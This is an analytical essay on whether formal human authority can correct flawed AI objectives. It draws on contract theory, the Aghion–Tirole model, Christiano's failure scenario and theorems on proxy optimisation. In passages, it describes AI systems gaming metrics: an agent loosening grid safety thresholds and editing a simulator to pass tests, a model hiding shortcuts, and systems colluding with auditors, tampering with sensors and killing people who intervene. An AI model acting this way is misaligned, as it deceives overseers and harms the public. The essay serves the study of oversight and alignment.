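# Whether human authority over institutions is enough to correct flawed AI objectives

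## Formal authority, real authority and what correction requires

Organisations delegate most of their decisions. A board appoints managers, the managers hire specialists, and each level keeps the right to overrule the level below it. When companies and public bodies hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), they usually let the system propose a decision, or make thousands of small ones, while a person or committee keeps the right to reverse them. Legislators and managers rely on that right as a safeguard against a system that pursues the wrong objective, but it is weaker than it looks if the people who hold it cannot evaluate what they approve.

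Suppose a school district's board approves an AI-designed purchasing system for canteen food. The system drafts the tenders, scores the bids and places the orders. The board can cancel any contract, or scrap the whole system, by a simple vote. It wants affordable, safe food that children will eat. The system's objective is narrower because the AI could build it only from figures the district already had: the price per delivered meal, the share of deliveries that arrive on time, and the number of food-safety incidents. After two years all three have improved. But the winning suppliers' meals, which freeze well, have little taste, and the children throw away about half of what they get. The district does not measure this waste, and the board is pleased with the system and renews it every spring.

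### Flaws that no figure records

The purchasing system is running without malfunction, but it has an *objective flaw*, a gap between what its makers built or trained it to achieve and what the people it serves want from it. The price per delivered meal is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, in this case feeding children well at a reasonable cost.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its actions during training, with a contract. Economists and lawyers accepted long ago that nobody can write a complete contract. Drafters fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too costly to spell out, and leave out others because no court could verify them. Designers of reward functions face much the same obstacles, and the paper concludes that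 misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Human contractors also work under incomplete terms, mostly without disaster. A removal man paid per box will still walk around a vase in his way, because law, custom and embarrassment make up for what his contract leaves out. A human canteen buyer who saw full bins would probably order different food, whatever the contract said. The contrast with AI systems is less stark than it was in 2018, since a current language model can readily state that children ought to eat their lunch, but a system that can state this norm still has no data on how full the bins are.

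A flaw is *measured* if its harm worsens some number that the responsible institution tracks, and *unmeasured* if it worsens none. If the frozen meals had made children ill, the incident count would have risen and the board would have asked why. Uneaten food doesn't change any of the three figures, so the flaw is unmeasured, even though it is obvious to every child in the district and to the cooks who scrape the trays. If the district began to count complaints, and complaints rose, the flaw would become measured without any change in the food.

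*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app and cuts those that look little used. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so they hardly appear in the data. They know their bus has gone, but in the company's records the cut looks like a sensible saving.

There is also reason to expect more problems in whatever nobody measures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's result in contract theory that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some, strong rewards for the measurable ones pull effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Sometimes the principal does better to pay a flat salary and leave an easily measured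 result out of the contract. Similarly, if the school district presses harder on price, the food could get worse. And since institutions tend to repair the flaws they measure, the flaws that remain may be mostly unmeasured ones. This report refers to that reasoning as the selection argument.

### Four steps, of which a right to decide secures one

To correct a flaw in an AI system's objective, people have to notice it, trace it to its cause, decide to act, and change the system. *Correctability* is the practical ability to do all four. *Formal authority*, the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, secures only the ability to decide.

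In the school district, noticing means that someone with a vote learns about the bins. The cooks know about them, but they may doubt that it is their place to question a system the board admires. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes this problem with a term from aviation, the "authority gradient". When people differ widely in rank, experience or capability, the junior ones may keep their concerns to themselves, and the paper suggests that the same may happen in delegation to AI.

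Tracing is easy to overlook. Suppose the board does hear about the waste, blames the supplier and dismisses it. The system then runs a new tender with the same scoring rule, and a similar firm wins with similar meals. The board has noticed a real harm and used its authority, but the flaw is still there. To correct it, somebody must trace the waste to the weight that the scoring rule puts on price.

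The board then exercises its formal authority by voting. This authority can also help with the earlier steps, because the board can order an audit of food waste or demand to see the scoring rule, but it must first suspect a problem.

The last step is harder when the system belongs to someone else. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial AI model. The vendor fixes the model's values and limits in training, the organisation that deploys it writes the prompts and workflows, and the organisation's staff ask the questions. The organisation can adjust only the second and third levels. Park treats the vendor's training as a limit on how far a customer can move the model's recommendations from their default, and measures that distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.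 If a model recommends option B in 90% of neutral trials, a customer needs an allowance of at least 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) to bring it to even odds. The minimum rises to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A customer therefore needs a larger allowance to reverse a stronger default, and the vendor sets that allowance.

Park tested the idea on 20 two-way business decisions with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training (the stage that fits a model to its vendor's values) and one from after it. Alignment made Llama much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure from context, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and useful, because it blocks harmful reversals as well as reasonable ones. An organisation that trains and hosts its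 own model escapes the problem, but many organisations do neither. They have the right to stop using the system, but that right does not give them a means of repairing it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, took a different approach and arrived at a comparable list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes four conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system actually reduces risk. The overseer needs *causal power*, an action that would make a relevant difference, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge (though not perfect knowledge) to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The overseer also needs *self-control*, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight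 of AI* (2025) adopts the same conditions and adds advice on making the work meaningful enough that overseers continue to meet them.

People need epistemic access to notice a problem and trace it to an AI system's objective, and causal power to change that objective. Formal authority guarantees neither. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. A vote to replace the supplier is close to a pseudo-option.

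All this suggests defining control without reference to rights, as Chin and colleagues do. They say that someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a good model of whatever the decision-maker is trying to influence. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. By this standard, the school board controls the price of lunch but not whether children eat, even though its legal position is the same for both.

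### The Aghion–Tirole model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have rights over a board that they hardly control, top executives often dominate the board, and those executives in turn approve projects from their divisions that they have barely examined. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will not do so if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same thing.

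The model has a principal (she) and an agent (he), who will carry out at most one project. They have at least three candidates, which all look alike at the start. At least one would hurt her so badly that picking blindly is worse for her than doing nothing, which yields zero. Her preferred project gives her a benefit of B. His preferred project gives him a private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects, and gives her on average a fraction α (alpha) of B. Alpha measures how well their interests agree. When alpha is 1, his preferred project is as good for her as her own, and when it is near 0, his project is almost worthless to her.

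The principal and the agent both investigate the projects. The principal learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, while the agent learns them with probability e. Reaching probability E takes the principal effort g(E), and each further increase in E takes more effort than the one before. The agent then makes a recommendation, and the principal chooses.

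With probability E she knows the payoffs, picks her own favourite and gets B. With probability (1 − E)e only he knows them. He recommends his favourite, she accepts it, and she can expect αB. In the remaining cases neither knows anything and nothing happens. Her expected utility is therefore

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the probability that he is informed and the principal is not. In those cases his preference determines the decision, although the principal could still overrule him.

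She accepts his proposal because her alternatives are worse. The proposal is worth αB to her, which is more than the zero she gets from doing nothing. If she picks another project at random, she risks the one that hurts her. Aghion and Tirole say that a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps". *Rubber-stamping* means approving a proposal without being able, or without trying, to judge it independently. In this model it is a sensible response to ignorance, and urging her to be more conscientious would not change it.

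To illustrate the loss, suppose B is 100 and the agent is well informed, with e = 0.9. The payoffs in the table don't account for the effort she puts into learning.

| | She learns the payoffs half the time (E = 0.5) | She seldom learns them (E = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent has real authority | 45% | 85.5% |
| Her payoff if α = 0.8 | 86 | 73.4 |
| Her payoff if α = 0.2 | 59 | 22.1 |

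Her formal authority is the same in every cell. By giving up most of her checking, she loses 12.6 when interests agree well and 36.9 when they agree badly. In the first case, she is right to give it up if checking would have meant a loss greater than 12.6.

By the same formula, a little more checking is worth (1 − αe)B per unit of E, which is 28 when α = 0.8 and 82 when α = 0.2. She will raise E until one more unit is no longer worth the effort, so she checks less the more she trusts the agent, which is reasonable as long as her trust is justified.

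The table holds e fixed, but in the full model it varies. An agent who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so he investigates more when she checks less. This is the main benefit that Aghion and Tirole see in loosening control. But even if e rose to 1 in the right-hand column, her payoffs would be 81 and 24, still below those in the left-hand column.

Real authority can shift to subordinates while formal authority stays with their superiors. The paper lists six factors that cause this: overload, lenient rules, urgency, reputation, performance measurement and the presence of several superiors. Overload is the simplest. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so E falls. Yet in the model, a firm does best when its superiors are permanently overloaded, because staff have more reason to take initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere.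 Management scholars call the number of people one manager can supervise the span of control, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats it as a central question for AI oversight too.

Urgency limits investigation because delay forfeits profit. If a product will soon be obsolete, the principal investigates only briefly, and if α is high enough she does not investigate at all. Reputation also matters, since a superior who wants keen subordinates may let them have their way in small things even when she knows better. If she can measure performance well, she can pay the agent by results, which leads him to propose more and her to check less.

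Where several superiors share the gains, each has an incentive to leave the checking to the others. Many monitors sometimes catch more than one would, but Chin and colleagues recount an episode that illustrates the problem. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people read its slogan, which reportedly came from a generative AI tool, as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval. Some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised the history. The slogan was reportedly added later without approval, so careful readers might have missed it too. A boycott followed and the chief executive lost the job. A part-time school board with a long agenda and a tender deadline is not in a much better position if each of its nine members assumes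 that another has read the annex.

Formal authority can still be useful when its holder is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole point out that their result depends on how they set up the payoffs. Suppose one of the projects the agent might propose would cause the principal a loss, and he can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to sign until he has ruled that project out. A board can likewise refuse to sign a contract until the vendor provides evidence ruling out such a loss. This is probably the best use an uninformed principal can make of her rights, but she must be able to verify the evidence and have some idea of which loss to ask about. A board worried about food poisoning will ask for evidence about that risk and may not ask about others.

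### Where the model fits AI badly

In the model, alpha is given and the principal knows its value. She may know nothing about the available projects and still know how far to trust the agent who recommends one. When an objective has an undiscovered flaw, she no longer knows how far to trust the agent. The school board believes that its purchasing system has an alpha of perhaps 0.8, but the true value is nearer 0.2. It therefore stops checking once another unit of E costs 28, although that unit is worth 82. At E = 0.05, it expects a payoff of 73.4 and gets 22.1.

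The insufficient checking may do less damage than the failure to fix the disagreement itself. Aghion and Tirole mention in passing that a principal could raise alpha through recruitment, training or rules about what subordinates may do. The equivalents for AI are retraining the system, changing its objective or buying a different one, but nobody will pay to fix a disagreement they haven't found.

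In the original setting, the principal would soon discover a mistake of this size because her payoff is a verifiable profit. If she expects 73 and the accounts show 22, she will investigate. The board's payoff depends partly on the price of lunch, which it records, and partly on whether children eat, which it does not. If the whole shortfall is in the unrecorded part, the records match the board's expectations and it has no reason to revise its estimate of alpha. In the model, an unmeasured flaw therefore lowers the payoff and also removes the evidence that would have led the principal to check more.

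Later work on AI has kept the assumption in a modified form. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm that employs both a human agent and an AI system. The system learns the payoffs with a probability E that everyone knows, at no further cost, and when it learns them it picks the project that the principal prefers. They focus on the human, who may "fall asleep at the wheel". As the system becomes more reliable, the worker gains less from finding things out and puts in less effort, even where the worker has the final say. In some cases the firm does better with a less reliable system, because the worker then puts in more effort. A variant allows for bias, so that the system sometimes recommends an inferior project. The principal knows how often that happens, however, and a known bias is a manageable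 problem, quite different from a bias nobody has discovered.

The 1997 model also fits AI poorly in its treatment of effort. Its human agent needs encouragement and shows more initiative when the principal checks less. Athey and colleagues note that AI systems have no significant effort costs once developed. If so, the case for leaving an agent unchecked is weaker for AI than for people, because the principal saves her own time but gains little else, and she loses just as much control.

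Agents also choose what information to share. In the 1997 model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's will withhold information that would make her checking easier, because a better-informed superior would overrule him more often. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend this point to AI systems capable of acting strategically, suggesting that what such a system tells its overseers may depend on how it expects them to use the information. They called this part of their analysis speculative. The purchasing system can leave the board uninformed without acting strategically, because the board never asked for the relevant figure.

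One obvious remedy is to learn alpha instead of treating it as fixed. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that the classic theories of delegation largely predate modern AI, and proposes a policy that keeps adjusting an AI system's authority by Bayesian learning, the updating of probabilities as evidence comes in. This is better than setting the authority once, but it needs evidence that would look different if the objective were flawed. The district measures price, punctuality and safety, and the bland frozen meals do at least as well on all three as good meals would. Two years of such figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether children are eating, and a careful statistician would leave that part of the estimate unchanged. A board that reads them as proof of success will raise its estimate, and next spring it may let the system run the kitchens too.

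## A scenario in which people judge automated industry only by results

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, has described a future in which people could not tell what the machines in a factory were for. A board member can spot a problem in a canteen by visiting at lunchtime, but visiting one of these factories would be useless. For most of the scenario, people still own the factories and have the right to close them.

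The idea comes from "You get what you measure", the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or they can build a model of Bob and use it to find the action most likely to win his vote. Neither method works for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Trial and error works for goals that people can easily measure over a short time, but for other goals they need to understand what they are doing and why it should work.

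Christiano gives five pairs of goals to show the difference.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

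Each goal on the left is a proxy for the one on the right. Institutions already favour the goals on the left, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. A police force that aims for few complaints and a public sense of security may at first achieve both by preventing crime. Eventually it finds that it can also hide its failures and put pressure on people who complain.

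For a while people notice such things, improve the proxies and add restrictions. As the economy becomes more complex, this repair work gets too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and also need an objective that is easy to measure. There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. (The essay's second part is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The first part needs no such motive.)

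### The story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes this scenario in detail. "Outer" alignment concerns whether developers train a system on the right objective, and "inner" alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues it. In the story, the inner problem turns out to be small, so the systems try to achieve what their training rewarded.

The scenario begins with a boom in which machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They also design the robots and the next factories, and invest based on forecasts and audits from other systems. Defence contractors use them to design drones. At this stage the activity still makes sense to the people involved.

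Then people lose the ability to assess the designs. Developers could once train a system to produce factory plans that looked good to people, but this stops working when nobody understands what the robots in a factory are doing, or how a plan trades quality against cost and robustness. Investment proposals come to depend on strange predictions, such as future electricity prices, that no investor can evaluate. So people judge by results. They know that the company pays its shareholders, customers like the products, their account balances go up and their cities survive the war games.

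The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to support it. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city if they can corrupt communications to make everything there seem fine.

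People fix all three. They penalise the adviser heavily if an investment later turns out to be a fraud, they score the factory on corrected accounts, and they check on the city by satellite. These repairs go deeper than dismissing a canteen supplier, since they change what the systems learn. But the penalty for fraud applies only when someone discovers the fraud. A system can avoid it by being honest or by choosing actions that nobody will ever recognise as fraud, and the training signal is the same in both cases. (Google saw a small version of this in 2026, when an accidental training penalty led a model to take more of its shortcuts without mentioning them.)

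To be safer, people add more checks. They audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. When untraceable drones threaten cities with theft, kidnapping and extortion, governments bring in rules and surveillance that make attacks easier to attribute. Hardly anyone understands how the rules work, but people can tell that they are safe. Hardly anyone understands the treaties between states either, but people take the absence of deaths as evidence that the treaties work.

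Humans keep formal authority throughout. Human chief executives decide what to delegate, but they can discuss their companies only with talking points from AI assistants. Governments could still close the new factories and let experts study them. A country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can produce convincing forecasts of that outcome. Most people are also healthier and live in better houses, so anyone who argues for a shutdown must weigh a vague fear against many visible benefits.

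For a time, AI watchdogs explain which developments are dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people cannot tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, because a system trained to find alarming stories will always find some. If they investigate a claim, one set of AI auditors reports no problem, while a more sceptical set always reports one but cannot demonstrate it in a way they would understand. Taking a factory apart doesn't help, because it is full of components they cannot understand, and following a part along the supply chain does not show what it is for.

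People would have prevented any catastrophe that was going to show up on camera, because the systems would have forecast it. The catastrophe that happens is therefore one that no report records. Machines break into the sensors or destroy them, disrupt communications, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and every measure that the systems learned to optimise still indicates that all is well.

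Experts who think about it are not very surprised. Any system that builds a better sensor has to optimise some metric that people already have, so people can extend what they see only by anticipating new kinds of problems themselves. By the end of the scenario, they are far too slow at this to keep up with the automated economy.

The corrections that work in the story depend on harm reaching people by a route that the systems do not control. The client learns about the Ponzi scheme when he asks for his money, because his adviser cannot control whether the bank pays out. Judging by results is reasonable as long as such routes exist. It stops being reasonable when the systems being judged have also built the sensors, the communications and the auditors, because they can then produce good reports even when the results are bad.

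### How likely Christiano thinks this is

Christiano opens the story by warning that it is not a central forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He suspects that a real society would be less united, and that AI systems might commit widespread fraud much earlier, until the mechanisms for correcting them collapsed, which would be a different and visible kind of failure.

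In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognizable in about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He would find it much less frightening if the change took far longer, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The story also leaves out the huge amount of alignment research that people and AI assistants would be doing in the meantime.

Christiano expects a milder outcome than the ending suggests. Replying to comments on the 2019 essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In December 2021 he said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance of success. He thought the loss would be close to total if people failed as badly as possible.

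The default failure he described to Filan involves little violence. He imagined a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, but somehow nothing happens. The rich person does not know whom to talk to, cannot find out what is going on and has nobody to hold accountable. This person has formal authority but no real authority. Unlike the story's ending, this failure doesn't require anyone to break into a camera.

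### The selection argument as a calculation

Institutions that fix the flaws they measure are left mostly with flaws they don't measure. This selection argument does not depend on fast progress or clever machines. A simple calculation with invented numbers makes it precise.

Suppose an institution's AI systems have 1,000 flaws in their objectives, 900 measured and 100 unmeasured. At each review, staff remove half of the remaining measured flaws. They also remove 2% of the remaining unmeasured ones, perhaps because a cook speaks up or a journalist visits. After five reviews, about 28 measured flaws (900 × 0.5⁵) and about 90 unmeasured ones (100 × 0.98⁵) remain.

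This is mostly good news. The total number of flaws has fallen by 88%, and there is no sign in the arithmetic that the institution would have done better without reviews. But three quarters of the remaining flaws are unmeasured, compared with a tenth at the start, and the institution's own figures have become a poor guide to them. Measured flaws have fallen by 97%. If the institution assumed that unmeasured flaws had fallen as fast, it would expect about 31 of the original 1,000 flaws to remain, when there are 118.

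Institutions also keep changing their systems, and each change can introduce new flaws. Suppose 900 measured and 100 unmeasured flaws arrive before every review. The number of each kind levels off when each review removes as many flaws as arrive between reviews. Just before a review, that number equals the arrivals divided by the removal rate, which is 900 / 0.5 = 1,800 for measured flaws and 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 for unmeasured ones.

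| | Measured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After five reviews, with no new flaws | 28 | 90 | 76% |
| In the long run, with new flaws before each review | 1,800 | 5,000 | 74% |

In the long run there are more flaws than at the start, although the reviews work exactly as well as before. Unmeasured flaws take time to build up. If the institution begins with no flaws, they outnumber the measured ones from the 23rd review. This takes 23 years if the institution changes and reviews its systems annually, and about five months if it does so weekly.

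The result depends heavily on the assumption that staff find only 2% of the unmeasured flaws at each review. If they found 10%, the stock of unmeasured flaws would settle at 1,000, and most flaws would be measured ones. With these arrivals, unmeasured flaws outnumber measured ones only if staff remove measured flaws at more than nine times the rate. Nobody knows this ratio for any real institution, and it probably differs a lot between a school canteen and a chip factory. Retiring whole systems would also remove flaws nobody had found, if the replacements didn't have the same flaws. A new purchasing system built from the same three figures probably would have them.

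New measurements also help. If the institution learned to measure half of the unmeasured flaws, 950 measured and 50 unmeasured flaws would arrive each time, and the stocks would settle at 1,900 measured and 2,500 unmeasured. In Christiano's story, adding measurements works for years.

### When optimisation produces the flaws

So far, the unmeasured flaws have arrived at a steady rate and survived the reviews. This passive filtering would happen even if the systems chose their designs at random. A system that searches for high scores also finds designs that score well because they sacrifice qualities that nobody measures, so harder optimisation introduces more unmeasured flaws. If it tripled their arrivals from 100 to 300, their total would level off at 15,000.

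*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an electricity company that uses a coding agent to maintain its grid software. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Both scores look fine, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. An agent that took random actions would almost never have made both changes.

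In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions this kind of sacrifice has no limit. Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that includes J of these attributes, where J is less than L. The system then changes the world step by step until its proxy score reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, the maximum.

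In one of their examples, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). They value the feed at A + B + C + D, but because user attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the feed starts out diverse and friendly but earns little, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7.

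| | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, and the true value rises from 16 to 20. But it keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being until the designers are worse off than before they switched it on. The proxy score rises throughout, so anyone watching only that score could not tell when the true value began to fall.

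The loss in this example is modest because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. The theorem deals with cases where at least one of them can fall much further. If the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough, complete optimisation of any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the states both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level. This condition is met, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it takes.

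The main step of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all states at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the system can still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute. This increases the proxy score, so the new state must be worse than the chosen level. A system that reaches the highest possible proxy score must therefore end up below that level.

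This result applies to a real institution only to the extent that its assumptions hold there. The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, but a school that served tastier food might also waste less and save money. Many institutions also have enough spare resources to improve several things at once, which the feed could not do because it was using all of its users' attention from the start. The theorem also concerns a system that endlessly optimises for an objective that nobody changes. It shows that a better optimiser can be worse for its owner, but not how soon that would happen.

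Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the other attributes as the person does. This is hard when the omitted attributes are many and partly unknown. The second remedy is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either to switch the system off or to give it a new proxy. In the worst case this doesn't help much, because a system that could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain should be off from the start. But if the system wastes nothing, the person can tell it to improve whatever matters most at the moment, and change the instruction before something else matters more. This makes the person steadily better off, as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

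The person in the model only uses the right to change the objective or stop the system, but they can also see the complete state of the world at every step, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. The result therefore supports formal authority less than it seems to. To have the same information, the feed's designers would have to know each day how much well-being the community had lost, and the school board would have to know what was in the bins. The guarantee covers flaws that are missing from the system's objective but visible to the person in charge, and an unmeasured flaw may be visible only to people who have no vote.

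Marklund and colleagues look at the same difficulty from the designer's side. They accept that people can usually patch an objective to rule out any particular failure once they have identified it. The trouble is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their theorem concerns objectives that judge only outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best plan for the objective it has. To keep such an agent above a safety threshold, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

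information needed (in bits) ≥ d / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The easiest outcome is the one for which this average is highest. The quantity d is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the safety threshold moves further above the expected result of an agent optimising an arbitrary objective. The designer needs many bits when p is small, because any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective must identify many alternatives.

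Suppose rewards run up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01. Then d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger quantities for a coding agent, with terabytes to specify a single outcome and a list of perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough judgements, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what makes the task hard than for estimating how hard it is. Its basic form also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although a second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes.

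They also prove, more encouragingly, that an agent of suitably limited capability can do better with an imperfect objective than an uninformed policy would. They leave open whether continually updating the objective, as the people in Christiano's story try to do, would avoid the catastrophe.

### Whether better AI would undo the problem

Several readers of the 2019 essay doubted this scenario. Tobias Baumann pointed out that people also optimise for what is easy to measure, especially in organisations, and asked why powerful AI should make this worse. He thought that if current systems cannot pursue goals that are hard to measure, this is a limitation of current methods, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue them.

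The history of policing supports the first half of this. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose figures influence promotions and pay. It seems to have made cities much safer at first, but officers later began to leave crimes out of the records or record them as less serious ones. Clarke, relying on a podcast, reports that New York's recorded crime was down 80% one year, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. People produced this gap without AI, and it was eventually uncovered partly because police officers can talk to interviewers.

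Christiano conceded much of Baumann's point. He agreed that AI need not prefer easy goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. His reason was that "machine learning" mostly refers to methods that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many things and do the one predicted to work. Both need a way to tell what works. Language models have since weakened this argument, because developers can now ask a model to grade qualities that a simple count can't measure, such as the clarity of an explanation. Such a grade is still a proxy, and a system can learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly.

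In another reply, Jan Kulveit saw reason for cautious optimism because human values may turn out to be a complex combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world. If so, sufficiently rich proxies could represent what people care about, though Kulveit was unsure whether this would last as systems grew. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this is the hope that the number of attributes in the proxy (J) can catch up with the number people care about (L).

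Carl Shulman argued that a world only partly under human control would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and with its help they would largely reverse problems such as Facebook's maximising of clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such problems, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

Christiano did not answer that comment directly. Another reader, SoerenMind, noted that partly aligned systems may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan works if people can check the solutions these systems produce, but if people could do that, supervising AI would already be fairly easy. Christiano makes a similar point in his 2021 story, where he assumes that powerful AI assistants are working hard on alignment but sees a reasonable chance that the problem is just not very tractable.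 Shulman's argument is strongest where checking a solution is much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. A new objective for a hospital or a police force is harder to check, because the people checking it would need to know which of its effects they had failed to measure.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, expected this part of the problem to be solved by default. He thought the essay seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, when people could use AI to improve it. Better reasoning would raise the chance that a principal understands what she approves (the E of Aghion and Tirole's model), which would address the cause of rubber-stamping. Christiano didn't reply to Shah's comment either, but in the 2021 story people have superb AI tutors and a better education than anyone before them. They come to understand more, but the automated economy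 changes much faster than they can learn.

So the disagreement with Shah is largely about whether AI will raise people's understanding as fast as it makes industry complicated. If it does, E need not fall. AI probably could keep up in a school district, where a board with a good AI assistant might well think to ask about food waste. But the story's factories mainly make components for other automated factories, several steps away from anything a person uses, so it is less clear what an ordinary owner would think to ask.

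### Whether a serious flaw could stay hidden

A simpler objection, which does not rely on better AI, is that if a flaw does enough harm to matter, somebody will suffer from it and people will eventually find out.

Donald Hobson offered a version of this in the 2019 discussion. A system that learns by trial and error to reduce reported crime might make the crime report forms longer, and people would quickly notice. Because the harms that people would miss are few and hard to find, the system would have to try many such tricks, and people would have to block each of them, before it found one that they missed. The resulting series of public outcries would make people slower to trust the next system.

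The selection argument can account for this by letting the removal rate rise with the harm. Suppose 10 of the 100 unmeasured flaws that arrive before each review are serious, and staff remove 20% of the serious ones at each review instead of 2%. The stock of serious flaws then settles at 50 instead of 500. Minor flaws, still removed at 2%, build up to 4,500. If real institutions behave like this, a growing stock of unmeasured flaws is a nuisance but seldom a danger.

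Christiano partly accepts the objection. When Shulman reminded him that an AI might tamper with the cameras, Christiano answered that most plausible ways of doing so pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognise these hints, and the tampering system would get a low reward. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. The people in his story feel safe because they remove every harm they can recognise.

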